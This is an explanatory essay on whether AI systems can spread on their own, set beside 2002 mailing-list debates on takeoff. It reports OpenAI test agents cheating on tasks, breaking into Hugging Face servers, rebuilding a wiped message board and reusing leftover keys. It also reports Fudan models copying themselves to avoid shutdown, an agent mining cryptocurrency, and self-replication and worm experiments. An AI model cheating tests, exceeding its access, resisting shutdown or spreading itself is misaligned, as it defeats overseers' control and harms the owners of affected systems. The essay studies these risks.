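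For its most severe alarms, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the average pace of the July intrusion, the agents would take about 80 more actions in that time. A 30-minute response would have been a great improvement on several days, and fast enough to help against a worm like Code Red, but Slammer infected nearly all its targets in about 10 minutes. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alarms to shut down the activity automatically, the same kind of remedy that researchers who studied Slammer proposed in 2003.

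### What survived the clean-ups

The clean-up on 5 July erased the agents' message board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had built another. OpenAI's technical report notes that the agents that built it came from a model whose training overlapped with the first board's existence. They did not need a surviving copy of the old board. The model could still find ways to communicate and faced the same impossible tasks, so repairing the computers left the main cause in place.

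Hugging Face's success on 13 July didn't end the incident either, because the agents were still running at OpenAI. Over the next six days they turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. On 19 July, a different model in a separate test found access keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator rights. This is a modest version of the surviving-copy argument, in which a model's habits and leftover access keys survive instead of a copy of the model.

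The case still differs from the network scenario in the most important ways. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, not to make themselves more intelligent, and they didn't improve their scores because they were wrong about how OpenAI graded the test. They ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, while Slammer infected about 75,000 computers. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models or software that its customers download. Security writer Bruce Schneier asked how this was different from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. One difference is that the Morris worm copied itself onto thousands of machines, while neither company reported that the OpenAI models had copied themselves anywhere.

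OpenAI could therefore have stopped the intrusion at any time by ending the test on its own computers, but it took so long because nobody there knew the intrusion was happening. Even after they found out, shutting the models down took time. Staff began ending the tests on 19 July and reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. Six days later, they found one more version still running.

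## How close have AI systems come to spreading on their own?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but neither company has reported that the agents copied themselves. In separate experiments by researchers, AI systems have set up working copies of themselves on other machines and spread through small networks. Usually, people had asked the systems to do this and had made the machines easy to enter.

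### Copying on request

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, a set of tests that breaks self-replication into parts, such as obtaining computers, getting hold of a model's parameters and keeping a copy running for a long time. The Institute tested five leading models and concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they succeeded at many of the parts and were improving quickly. The models struggled with identity checks and with setting up lasting copies.

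A model can do well on each step of a task and still usually fail to finish it. For example, a model that completes each of ten steps 90% of the time gets through all ten only 35% of the time.

Xudong Pan and his colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process of self-replication. In their first study, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they connected two computers over a local network, and an AI system on one set up a working copy of itself on the other. Because of the possible danger, they repeated the experiment on a single isolated machine.

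In their second and much larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues tested 32 AI systems on virtual machines inside one server, with ten trials for each. They asked each system to replicate itself onto a machine it had access to, without telling it how. A trial counted as a success only if the copy was running, answered messages and could continue without the original. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once.

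The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. These rates are very rough because each model had only ten trials. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

Pan and colleagues separately tested how the AI responded to the prospect of being shut down. In one scenario, they instructed it to avoid shutdown. In another, the AI was working on an unrelated task when it came across signs that people intended to shut it down, and in some cases it copied itself without being told to. Those cases show that a model can copy itself unprompted, but not how likely it is to do so.

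OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models at around the same time and judged the risk of self-replication minimal, even though those models ranked well above the ones that copied themselves at Fudan. Pan and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the software around the model, which lets it run commands and plan its next steps. The tasks also differed, in that Fudan's systems didn't have to pay for a computer, pass an identity check or get past serious defences. RepliBench suggests that the first models able to copy themselves would still have had trouble finding computers to run on.

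*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), published in May by the research group Palisade, added hacking to the self-replication task. Freely available models could complete the whole process against simple targets, and the leading companies' models succeeded much more often. Within 12 months, the success rate of Anthropic's best models rose from 6% to 81% and that of OpenAI's rose from 0% to 33%, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

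Anthropic runs Claude on its own servers, so an agent would have to steal Claude's parameters before it could make an independent copy. Otherwise, whatever it left on another machine would either run a different model or stop working when Anthropic switched off its servers. The 81% therefore doesn't measure how often Claude could escape from Anthropic. Pan and colleagues had mainly chosen models that anyone can download for this reason.

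### A worm on 33 machines

Worms like Slammer could exploit only the flaws their programmers had chosen. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026), published in June 2026 by a team based mainly at the University of Toronto, describes a prototype without that limit. It uses a language model to work out a separate way to attack each machine. The team chose a free model small enough to run on a single graphics processor because, as they explain on their group's website, CleverHans, they wanted to find out whether such models really were too weak to be a serious threat.

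The team released the worm 15 times in an isolated virtual network of 33 machines. These included Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices, all with weaknesses that are common in company networks. Each run lasted seven days, and nobody helped the worm once it had started. On average it took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies was seven generations. (The paper also gives 73.8% as the share of the network that the worm broke into, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure matches the share of the 31.3 correctly identified vulnerabilities.)

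The worm also used published advisories to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training ended. Owners had six months to repair the flaw that Slammer used, but they might have only days against a worm that can act on each new announcement. The prototype relied on known flaws that the researchers had planted, so the experiment is not evidence that a small model could discover new ones by itself.

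The prototype took about five days to infect half of the 33-machine network, according to Gizmodo, because it had to examine each machine before it could get in. Starting from one machine, that is about four doublings, or one roughly every 30 hours. Code Red doubled at least 48 times as fast and Slammer more than 12,000 times as fast. The researchers expect AI worms to get faster as models improve and computers run them more efficiently.

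Guan and colleagues left out anything that would help the worm hide, and built in features to contain it. Outside the laboratory, a similar worm would meet better-defended machines, but a criminal might also give it ways to hide. The 62% figure could therefore overstate or understate what such a worm would do there.

### Fifteen television boxes

The Toronto worm needed some machines with graphics processors powerful enough to run its model. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether an AI could copy itself using much cheaper equipment. They work for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

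In one experiment, which didn't involve breaking into computers, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each and split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's free Gemma 4 model across them. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they ran it at 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a thousand tokens, or a page or two of text, would take about 43 minutes.

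In 2001 Finney wondered whether a mind could run on a slow, scattered network. The boxes are modest evidence that it can, though very slowly.

In a home test described in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, the blogger Saxton (2026) ran a model with one billion parameters on a small, cheap computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as each TV box. It wrote about 13 tokens a second, more than 30 times as fast as the 15 boxes. But when Saxton gave it a list of three devices it could control and told it to refuse requests for anything else, it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list. A model that makes this kind of mistake is unlikely to manage a long series of steps on an unfamiliar machine.

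Zhou and Freeman also tested whether small models could get themselves running on unfamiliar hardware. A model with nine billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine types. Ordinary malware usually can't, because its author has to prepare it for each type.

The copying experiment ran behind a firewall on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face had used to investigate the July intrusion into its systems, reached all eight in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the whole process. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman gave what they called a rough estimate that small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating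 AI warning and its critics* (2026).

Even then, an AI living on household devices would spread slowly. Zhou and Freeman expected the number of infected devices to double every few days. *Anthropic Warns "AI Worms" Will Infect Your Smart Home Devices* (Landymore, 2026) quotes a description of such a slow-spreading AI as a "digital slime mold". If the number doubled every three days, the AI would need about nine weeks to get from one device to two million, roughly the size of Kimwolf, an existing botnet made up mostly of TV boxes.

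Nine weeks should be enough time for people to act, but only if they realize what is happening. OpenAI's staff misread the signs for more than six weeks before the July break-in. In six weeks, an AI that doubled every three days would spread from one device to about 16,000.

Defenders would have some advantages. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that a spreading model would have to send large files between devices that don't normally communicate. Internet providers could notice this and quarantine the affected customers. Unlike an ordinary worm, an AI worm has to copy a whole model, which slows its spread and makes it most visible while it is sending the model to another device.

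### How much help did they have?

All of the AI systems that completed the process had help that a runaway AI would have to do without.

| Experiment | What people asked for | What the target machines were like | What else people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, 2025 | A copy, with no steps given | The AI had access to them | General-purpose software for running commands and planning |
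| *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026 | A break-in and a copy | Simple targets with known weaknesses | Software that approved the AI's commands automatically |
| Guan and colleagues, 2026 | Spread through the network | 33 machines with common weaknesses | A large program that gave the model technical knowledge it lacked |
| Zhou and Freeman, 2026 | Spread through the network | 8 imitation devices that required no login | A separate server to run the model in charge |

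Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, criticized Anthropic's report. He objected that the researchers' own software had started the AI programs, and that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had deliberately left the targets without a login (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). He called the experiment "engineered to succeed". The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and The Register's Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections.

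Zhou and Freeman had admitted much of this in their report. They wrote that the missing login made their result an upper bound on real-world success. They also wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The remaining dispute is mostly about the forecast. Kurtzer is right that an easy test can't show how soon small models will get past real defences, and the estimate for the end of 2026 covers only the models' ability to pass the same easy test.

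The separate server is a bigger weakness than the missing login. The imitation devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so the model directing the spread ran on that server, and switching it off would presumably have stopped the spread. Anthropic warned about an AI with no central point to shut off. The Toronto worm comes closer, since it ran its model on the machines it had captured, but some of those machines had to be fairly powerful. Neither experiment produced an AI that could both run and spread using only cheap household devices.

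The security experts Live Science consulted about the May study thought it was too soon to panic. According to Live in the Future, a small website, the targets had flaws that a competent administrator would have fixed, and a program let the AI act without human review. The targets also had the graphics processors needed to run a model, whereas an AI on the open internet would have to find such machines itself.

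The usual reply is that the direction matters more than the level. Live Science quotes one commentator, Casanova-Mazet, as saying of the rise from 6% to 81%, "What is genuinely new is the trajectory." The rise is impressive, but it happened on one set of easy targets. Once models nearly always succeed on those, only harder targets can show whether they are still improving at what matters. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick took a middle position on Anthropic's report, treating it as a reminder to watch for such thresholds.

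Engadget's *What Happens When AI Starts Self-Replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) concluded that the danger is less new than it seems. Software that copies itself has a long history. Forrester's *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* compares the Toronto prototype with a line of experimental worms that goes back to Creeper, which predates the personal computer. Kimwolf captured two million devices without AI guidance.

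Guan and colleagues answer that those worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so people could stop them by repairing a fixed set of flaws. An AI worm can look for another way in when a flaw is repaired. Their experiment supports this, since the prototype got into very different kinds of machine. But repairs are still useful. The worm failed to reach more than a third of a network that the researchers had filled with weaknesses, and a well-maintained network would offer it fewer routes.

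### Copying is not improving

Unlike the program in Leitl's 2001 scenario, none of these systems became more intelligent as it spread. A seventh-generation copy of the Toronto worm ran the same free model as the first. The researchers had chosen that model beforehand, and the worm never trained a better one. The Fudan definition of success requires the copy to have the same functionality as the original.

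One partial exception comes from Anthropic's experiments, in which small models left notes for later copies. Their success rate at setting themselves up on a device rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The notes helped, but the model itself was unchanged, and a success rate can't rise above 100%. The process would become recursive only if good notes also made later copies better at finding things worth writing down, and if this carried over to harder tasks.

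Judging by the TV boxes, spreading might also make an AI more capable in another way. An AI that captured enough devices could switch from a model that fits on one of them to a bigger model that needs fifteen. That would be a real gain, but people would already have trained the bigger model, so the AI could become only as capable as the best model it could download. The bigger model would also run very slowly.

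Household devices would help even less with training a better model. Anthropic estimated that a botnet as large as Kimwolf, with about two million TV boxes, would have about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A single server room would be more useful for training. An AI that captured that many boxes would have about one part in 390,000 of the world's AI computing power, based on Epoch AI's count for the end of 2025.

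The experiments could have tested directly for improvement by giving a first-generation copy and a seventh-generation copy the same problems, such as in mathematics or AI research. With identical models and no notes, the two should score about the same. If the later copy reliably scored higher, that would be the first sign of the process Leitl described.

### Spreading before any takeoff

People on the mailing lists generally assumed that an AI able to spread across the internet on its own would be close to a takeoff or already past it. They didn't foresee a general-purpose model that could write programs and break into a poorly maintained computer but was far from being able to redesign itself.

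Two of the early predictions came close to what has happened. In 1995 Epstein described a program that multiplied without becoming more intelligent, and Leitl's milder scenario had a worm that could find security holes but had no mind. Neither man expected that companies would train capable models at great expense and then let anyone download them. The models used by the Fudan and Toronto teams were already public, so they didn't have to escape.

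A person who deliberately releases an AI worm seems more likely to start the spread than an AI that decides to replicate on its own initiative. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* distinguishes these two cases and judges that the second faces extra barriers. A criminal can choose the model, write the supporting software and pick the first victim, roughly as the researchers did in their experiments. An AI acting alone would have to do all this itself and would need some reason to try.

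The Fudan shutdown cases and the July intrusion are some evidence that such reasons can arise. Live Science also mentions a December 2025 study in which an experimental agent, built by scientists linked with the Chinese company Alibaba, left its test environment and used computing power to mine cryptocurrency without permission. Nobody had given the agent that purpose, but it isn't reported to have copied itself.

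A worm of modest intelligence could still do great damage. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* reports a survey in which experts estimated the likely losses. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled if the ability to make such worms became widely available. Their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the experts disagreed about what AI companies should do. But even without AI, the NotPetya worm of 2017 caused more than $10 billion in damage.

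Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their prototype to find and repair weaknesses. This might make networks harder for a cleverer program to capture. Leitl hoped an early, mindless worm would have the same effect, but the adapted prototype might achieve it without the disaster such a worm would cause.

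## How likely did they think it was, and what did they want done?

Leitl and Yudkowsky both believed that a hard takeoff was possible and might kill everyone. Leitl wanted people to stop trying to build a seed AI, while Yudkowsky wanted to build a safe one before somebody else built a dangerous one. They argued about this on the Extropians list over a weekend in June 2002, in a thread called "fluffy funny or hungry beaver?"

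### A weekend in June

The argument began with Leitl's objection to putting one small group's idea of morality into a runaway AI. Lee Corbin, another list member, answered that, whatever anyone else wanted, some small group would build an AI able to take over. He feared that the first to succeed would be people who had saved time by leaving out everything that might make the AI kind, so he wanted to encourage projects like Yudkowsky's, which at least tried to make an AI kind.

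Leitl answered on 8 June that experiments with a strong self-improvement loop could kill people, who are slow and depend on a vulnerable ecology. As long as people remained vulnerable, he wanted to reduce such experiments, starting with the most dangerous, and to have more technologies that would make people less vulnerable. He thought programs about as capable as an insect or a small mammal were fairly safe. He wrote that the plan might fail but sounded like "the most worthwhile route". He pointed out that Corbin, in writing "someone somewhere will do this", assumed that the chance was 100% and that nobody could intervene. Leitl thought a self-improving AI would be so hard to start that a project probably couldn't succeed and stay secret.

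Yudkowsky said that Leitl had agreed several times that a "hard edged Singularity" would occur naturally. Leitl denied any official agreement. He thought such a Singularity "feasible in principle" but made no forecast of how probable it was. He was much more definite that any seed AI that took off would by default become a Blight, and he trusted nobody "who goes on two legs" to build one. Two months earlier, he had written that getting an AI started was hard but became more probable the longer people waited.

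Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone could doubt the takeoff. "Smart minds build smarter minds," he wrote. "Positive feedback loop. The Singularity wants to be a hard takeoff." He didn't say there how long each step would take. He expected either a successful Singularity or human extinction. He counted anything that brought benevolent, greater-than-human minds into the world as success, but he thought a Friendly AI was "closest at hand". He also rejected Leitl's default, arguing that at current levels of computing power there was no reason to assume that someone clever enough to build a seed AI would get it wrong.

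The argument had started with a political objection. Leitl expected a very small group to write down whatever it thought people agreed on and put it into an AI that would enforce it everywhere, forever. He considered such absolute enforcement evil, whatever the rules were. Yudkowsky replied that any personal influence over humanity's entire future would be "undue influence", and that avoiding it was one of the main purposes of his theory. The AI was supposed to learn how people reason about right and wrong, not just adopt its programmers' conclusions. This answers the charge that he wanted to impose his own opinions, but not Leitl's worry about what happens if the method fails, since nobody could then overrule the AI.

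### Who would slow down first?

Leitl believed that people could considerably influence when a takeoff began and how violent its early stages were. He pictured a few exponential processes starting in a world that otherwise changes slowly. He argued that people could reduce the number of starting points and weaken the feedback, which would give everyone else time to adapt.

Yudkowsky thought the model was wrong and asked what real-world action would change either number: "Act of Congress? Waving magic wand?" Leitl had called enforcing a ban a separate issue that people would address in due time, but Yudkowsky called it "the crux of the entire issue". He argued that attempts to slow AI development would affect nonprofit and university research before commercial research, commercial before military research, and liberal democracies before rogue states. A ban might then do little to delay the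 first seed AI while making its builders more reckless.

Michael Roy Ames (2002) called Leitl's proposal "totally impractical" because nobody could stop such experiments when they could easily run on any of millions of computers around the world. He argued that if the good guys refused to use AI, the bad guys would use it anyway, so giving it up amounted to suicide. Ames accepted that a successful experiment had "a very strong probability" of ruining the world, but he thought it also had a very strong probability of producing humanity's most powerful friend and ally. He said the outcome would depend on how people built the AI.

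For the most capable AI, Ames's premise has proved wrong. A few companies train the leading models, in data centers with up to hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Governments can find buildings like that, so Leitl's doubts about secret projects look sensible. But Ames was right about what happens after training. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it, and no later ban can get the copies back.

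Leitl's long-term answer was uploading, which meant copying people onto fast hardware. He thought people were vulnerable mainly because biology is slow, and that uploads could eventually face a runaway AI "in person, and as meaningful players". Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have enough computing power to upload millions of people before someone used such power to build an AI. He recalled a plan Leitl had once sketched in a chat room, in which a small group of uploads would refrain from making themselves more intelligent until they had scanned a few million people and scattered them over the solar system. Leitl had since called this just a sample scenario, and in June he said he had no specific one. Yudkowsky's objection has held up well. By 2026 AI was writing most of the code at leading AI developers, and nobody had uploaded a person.

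Finney thought both men were taking too much for granted. He saw "little evidence that AI is on a successful path" and mentioned recent publicity about the failures of Cyc, Lenat's long attempt to give a computer common sense by entering facts and rules by hand. He knew of no mainstream AI researchers who endorsed Yudkowsky's plan. He thought nanotechnology, biotechnology and brain enhancement might cause severe problems long before AI did. Finney was right about the years that followed, when AI remained far from human ability, but less right about the order in which the technologies would advance, since AI has moved much faster than brain enhancement or the kind of nanotechnology the lists discussed.

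The fear of nanotechnology also explains some of Yudkowsky's hurry. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he set 2010 as the target date for a seed AI, and preferably 2005. He described the target as the probable deadline for finishing before somebody could destroy humanity with nanotechnological weapons, not as the most likely date. He wanted his supporters to be ready to oppose attempts to regulate AI, or to evade the regulations if they passed. If necessary, the project could move to Australia or even China.

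An earlier version of the same plan called for running the final program distributed over the internet. Yudkowsky dropped this idea largely because he expected public or government opposition, and a program spread across the internet would have been a "tempting target for regulation". He did so when no such law existed and no seed AI was close to completion, which is some evidence that the prospect of regulation can lead to restraint.

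Yudkowsky later changed his mind about slowing down. His public calls for a halt to advanced AI development drew wide attention in 2023, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a history of the former Singularity Institute. By then he also thought AI would almost certainly kill everyone, which is close to the default he had rejected when Leitl proposed it.

### "If I'm wrong, I'm wrong"

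On 15 October 2001, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that his estimate of the date was a curve that peaked at 2008 to 2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020. He assumed that there would be no nuclear war or violent uprising against technology, and that the Singularity Institute existed.

Leitl joked that forecasters who pick 2040 or 2050 can avoid looking foolish by escaping into an old people's home or a cryonics tank. Yudkowsky took the point seriously. On 16 October he gave a 90% probability that the Singularity would come between 2005 and 2020, or between 2005 and 2025 if nobody made an organized effort. He called forecasting it for 2050 "absurd", and said so publicly so that events could prove him right or wrong.

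These dates were new. In January 2001, another member recalled that Yudkowsky had first said 2035, then 2025, and was now saying 2008. Yudkowsky explained that he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power it would need by three or four orders of magnitude. He argued that because neurons fire only about 200 times a second, the brain uses enormous numbers of them to do work that a fast processor could do one step at a time. He added that nanotechnology was moving faster than he had expected.

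In the same discussion, Atkins asked how people could join or invest. Yudkowsky was forecasting that the project would change the world in about seven years, but he replied that the institute still had to get tax-exempt status, put the design into a form that engineers could work on, raise money and hire its first engineers before the work would start.

In January 2002, Yudkowsky gave the same outer range but now thought 2008 to 2015 more likely. He later explained that he had started from this narrower guess and moved the dates outward until anything beyond them seemed unlikely. People who set a range this way usually make it too narrow, because they have no independent check on their starting guess.

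No seed AI had taken off by 2020 or 2025. The *Timeline* records that the institute began developing a programming language for the project, called Flare, in July 2001 and cancelled it in 2003. That April, Yudkowsky was still looking for programmers and an executive director. The institute had described its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", but changed that mission in 2007.

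Ben Garfinkel, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), judges the forecast clearly wrong. He quotes a 2001 version in which the institute's final-stage AI would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020. He thinks Yudkowsky was overconfident about both the date and his own insights into AI. Garfinkel acknowledges that he picked examples of bad predictions, so his essay isn't a fair sample of Yudkowsky's record. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he was very young, that the institute called the date "only a guess", and that he has disowned what he wrote in those years.

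One missed forecast isn't enough to judge a forecaster, but the reasoning behind this one also looks worse in hindsight. The systems that eventually worked needed far more computing power than Yudkowsky expected. Someone may yet find a method that needs much less, but he had no evidence for one. The missed date is much weaker evidence about the speed of a takeoff, because an AI could arrive decades late and still improve very quickly.

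### Multiplying the odds

Yudkowsky's curve covers the arrival of the Singularity, not the AI's escape through the internet. In the June argument, neither he nor Leitl gave a probability for the escape. Critics later tried to estimate the probability of such scenarios by splitting them into parts. If each of the network scenario's five claims has a 70% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

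The calculation assumes that the five claims are independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that greater intelligence brings overwhelming practical power. If it does, each claim has a 95% chance of being true, and if it doesn't, each has a 45% chance. Each claim still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is the average of 0.95⁵ and 0.45⁵, or about 40%. Links between the claims can also lower that chance. For example, the progress that makes an AI better at breaking into computers may also help people defend them. If all we know is that each claim has a 70% chance, the chance that all five are true could be anything from zero to 70%.

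In the early 2010s, a critic on LessWrong applied the argument to the intelligence explosion. The critic wrote that an AI would improve itself explosively only if this was logically possible, physically possible, economically feasible and the default result of building a general AI, and if people developed such an AI quickly. The critic used antimatter to show that something possible may not be feasible. Half a gram would equal the Hiroshima bomb in explosive power, but producing that much would take two billion years.

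The critic put no numbers on the five premises, which was wise, because three of them are nested. Anything economically feasible is also physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible. If explosive self-improvement has a 70% chance of being economically feasible, the chance that all three premises are true is also 70%. Giving each premise 70% and multiplying would produce 34%, because it would count the same doubt three times.

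Yudkowsky later called this kind of mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example was a 2015 estimate by the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination into six stages, gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, and put his overall chance at 2%. Trump won the nomination, though that doesn't prove the method failed, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But Yudkowsky identified real faults in such estimates. People don't raise the odds of later stages enough to account for success in the earlier ones, they hesitate to give any stage a 98% chance, and they forget routes that skip a stage.

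The last fault is the basis of another reply to the critics. Wikipedia's article on the technological singularity says there are several paths to an intelligence explosion, and all of them would have to fail to prevent one. Three independent routes with a 17% chance each would give about a 43% chance that at least one succeeds. This repeats the independence mistake, but now it makes the estimate too high, because whatever blocks one route may block the others. The reply also covers more than AI takeover, since brain implants might lead to an intelligence explosion without making an AI any more likely to seize the internet.

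Abram Demski, a computer science student working on general AI, gave some of the most detailed estimates in an interview around 2012. He thought there was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2027. At the end of 2026, that estimate looks much better than Yudkowsky's dates. He also estimated how soon such an AI, given a fast internet connection, would become massively superhuman.

| Time allowed | If it gains no extra processing power | If it copies itself or gains processing power |
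|---|---|---|
| Hours | Very near zero | 1% |
| Days | Very near zero | 5% |
| Under five years | Very near zero | 90% |

Demski saw intelligence as a combination of knowledge and processing power. An AI on the internet would keep gaining knowledge, but he thought a lack of processing power would soon limit it and that rewriting its own program wouldn't help. His argument therefore makes a takeoff depend almost entirely on captured hardware, as Leitl's did. Even with that hardware, he gave a takeoff within days, the most popular version on the lists, only one chance in twenty.

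He also estimated the chance that a badly made AI would cause human extinction. In the scenario he found most plausible, the AI has long-term goals of its own (10%), has not learned to get along with people (10%), finds out how to use spare computing power on the internet (90%), has a goal that is very bad for people (50%) and has no equally capable rivals (10%). These multiply to 0.045%, which he rounded up to 0.1% to allow for other scenarios.

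The original version of the interview included an extra factor of 0.1, which made the product ten times too small, and Demski had based his final estimate on that product. A reader spotted the mistake in the arithmetic. The size of the answer doesn't seem to have made anyone suspicious, which suggests that people have little sense of whether such a risk is one in a thousand or one in ten thousand.

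Individual factors are just as uncertain. Demski put the chance of long-term goals at only 10% because he expected the industry to concentrate on systems without them. By 2026 companies were running models as agents, though usually with goals that people had set. Raising this factor to 90% would multiply the result by nine. The low estimate for an AI with no rivals looks more accurate, since companies run huge numbers of copies of competing models.

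Demski himself raised the best objection. He had listed things that might reduce the risk and multiplied them, "so that the risk gets smaller and smaller", and he wondered whether this reflected the real situation or only his habit of looking for reassuring factors. Splitting a scenario into parts helps show where people disagree, but it is a poor way to estimate the total risk unless someone looks just as hard for factors that would increase it.

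### Denying an AI its first machines

Leitl's most practical proposal was to make computers harder to take over. In April 2002, he wrote that an AI would use the first machines it captured to capture more, so it was worth reducing the number it could start with, even if people couldn't protect them all. He believed that a serious group could take over more than 80% of the world's networked hardware. He complained that "no one cares about this currently" and that the only visible response to poor security was to suppress reports of the flaws.

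People care much more now, and AI has made one form of protection, formal software verification, far less work. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Experts had needed 20 person-years to verify one small operating system kernel, seL4.

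The proofs are narrow, though. For one library, written for RISC-V chips, they show that certain test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't cover larger inputs or stolen passwords. And 123 libraries are a very small part of the software on the internet.

For most other software, AI is finding flaws much faster than people are fixing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public record of flaws found by AI. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Some of these may be close to being fixed, but a fix protects only the owners who install it, as Slammer's victims discovered. In the meantime, another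 AI could find and use the same flaws.

Better security would help against an AI that starts small and needs other people's computers, which is the kind Leitl feared. It would help less at first against an AI that already runs in a large data center. OpenAI had given its agents plenty of computing power before they broke into Hugging Face, so better security on the world's home computers would not have kept them from getting it.

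### Restraint since 2002

The Singularity Institute practised restraint by keeping ideas to itself. Around 2008, Demski offered to work with Yudkowsky on a formal theory of reasoning. Yudkowsky asked whether he would publish the correct theory if he found it. Demski said yes, and Yudkowsky decided that working together was too risky, because he thought someone with such a theory might need only a year to build a seed AI. In 2018, according to the *Timeline*, the organization made it a general policy to keep research private by default. This secrecy couldn't slow the large companies, which made their progress by a different method.

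Governments have begun to act, though not with the ban that Leitl had in mind. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An agreement between the two countries is the natural answer to Yudkowsky's objection that restraint slows the careful side first, because an agreement can bind both. But a channel for reporting incidents doesn't limit what either country builds. It could save time if an AI spread across borders, provided that one country recognized what was happening and was willing to admit it to the other.

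The European Commission has more direct powers over companies. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December, as relayed by Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

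This is the closest official counterpart to Leitl's call for fewer dangerous experiments, although the Commission is acting after the experiments took place. It may not have authority over them, because some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers this kind of testing, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the law applies to finished products but not to the period in which developers first discover what a new model can do. Both companies had made their incidents public, and a developer that kept a similar escape secret would be harder to investigate.
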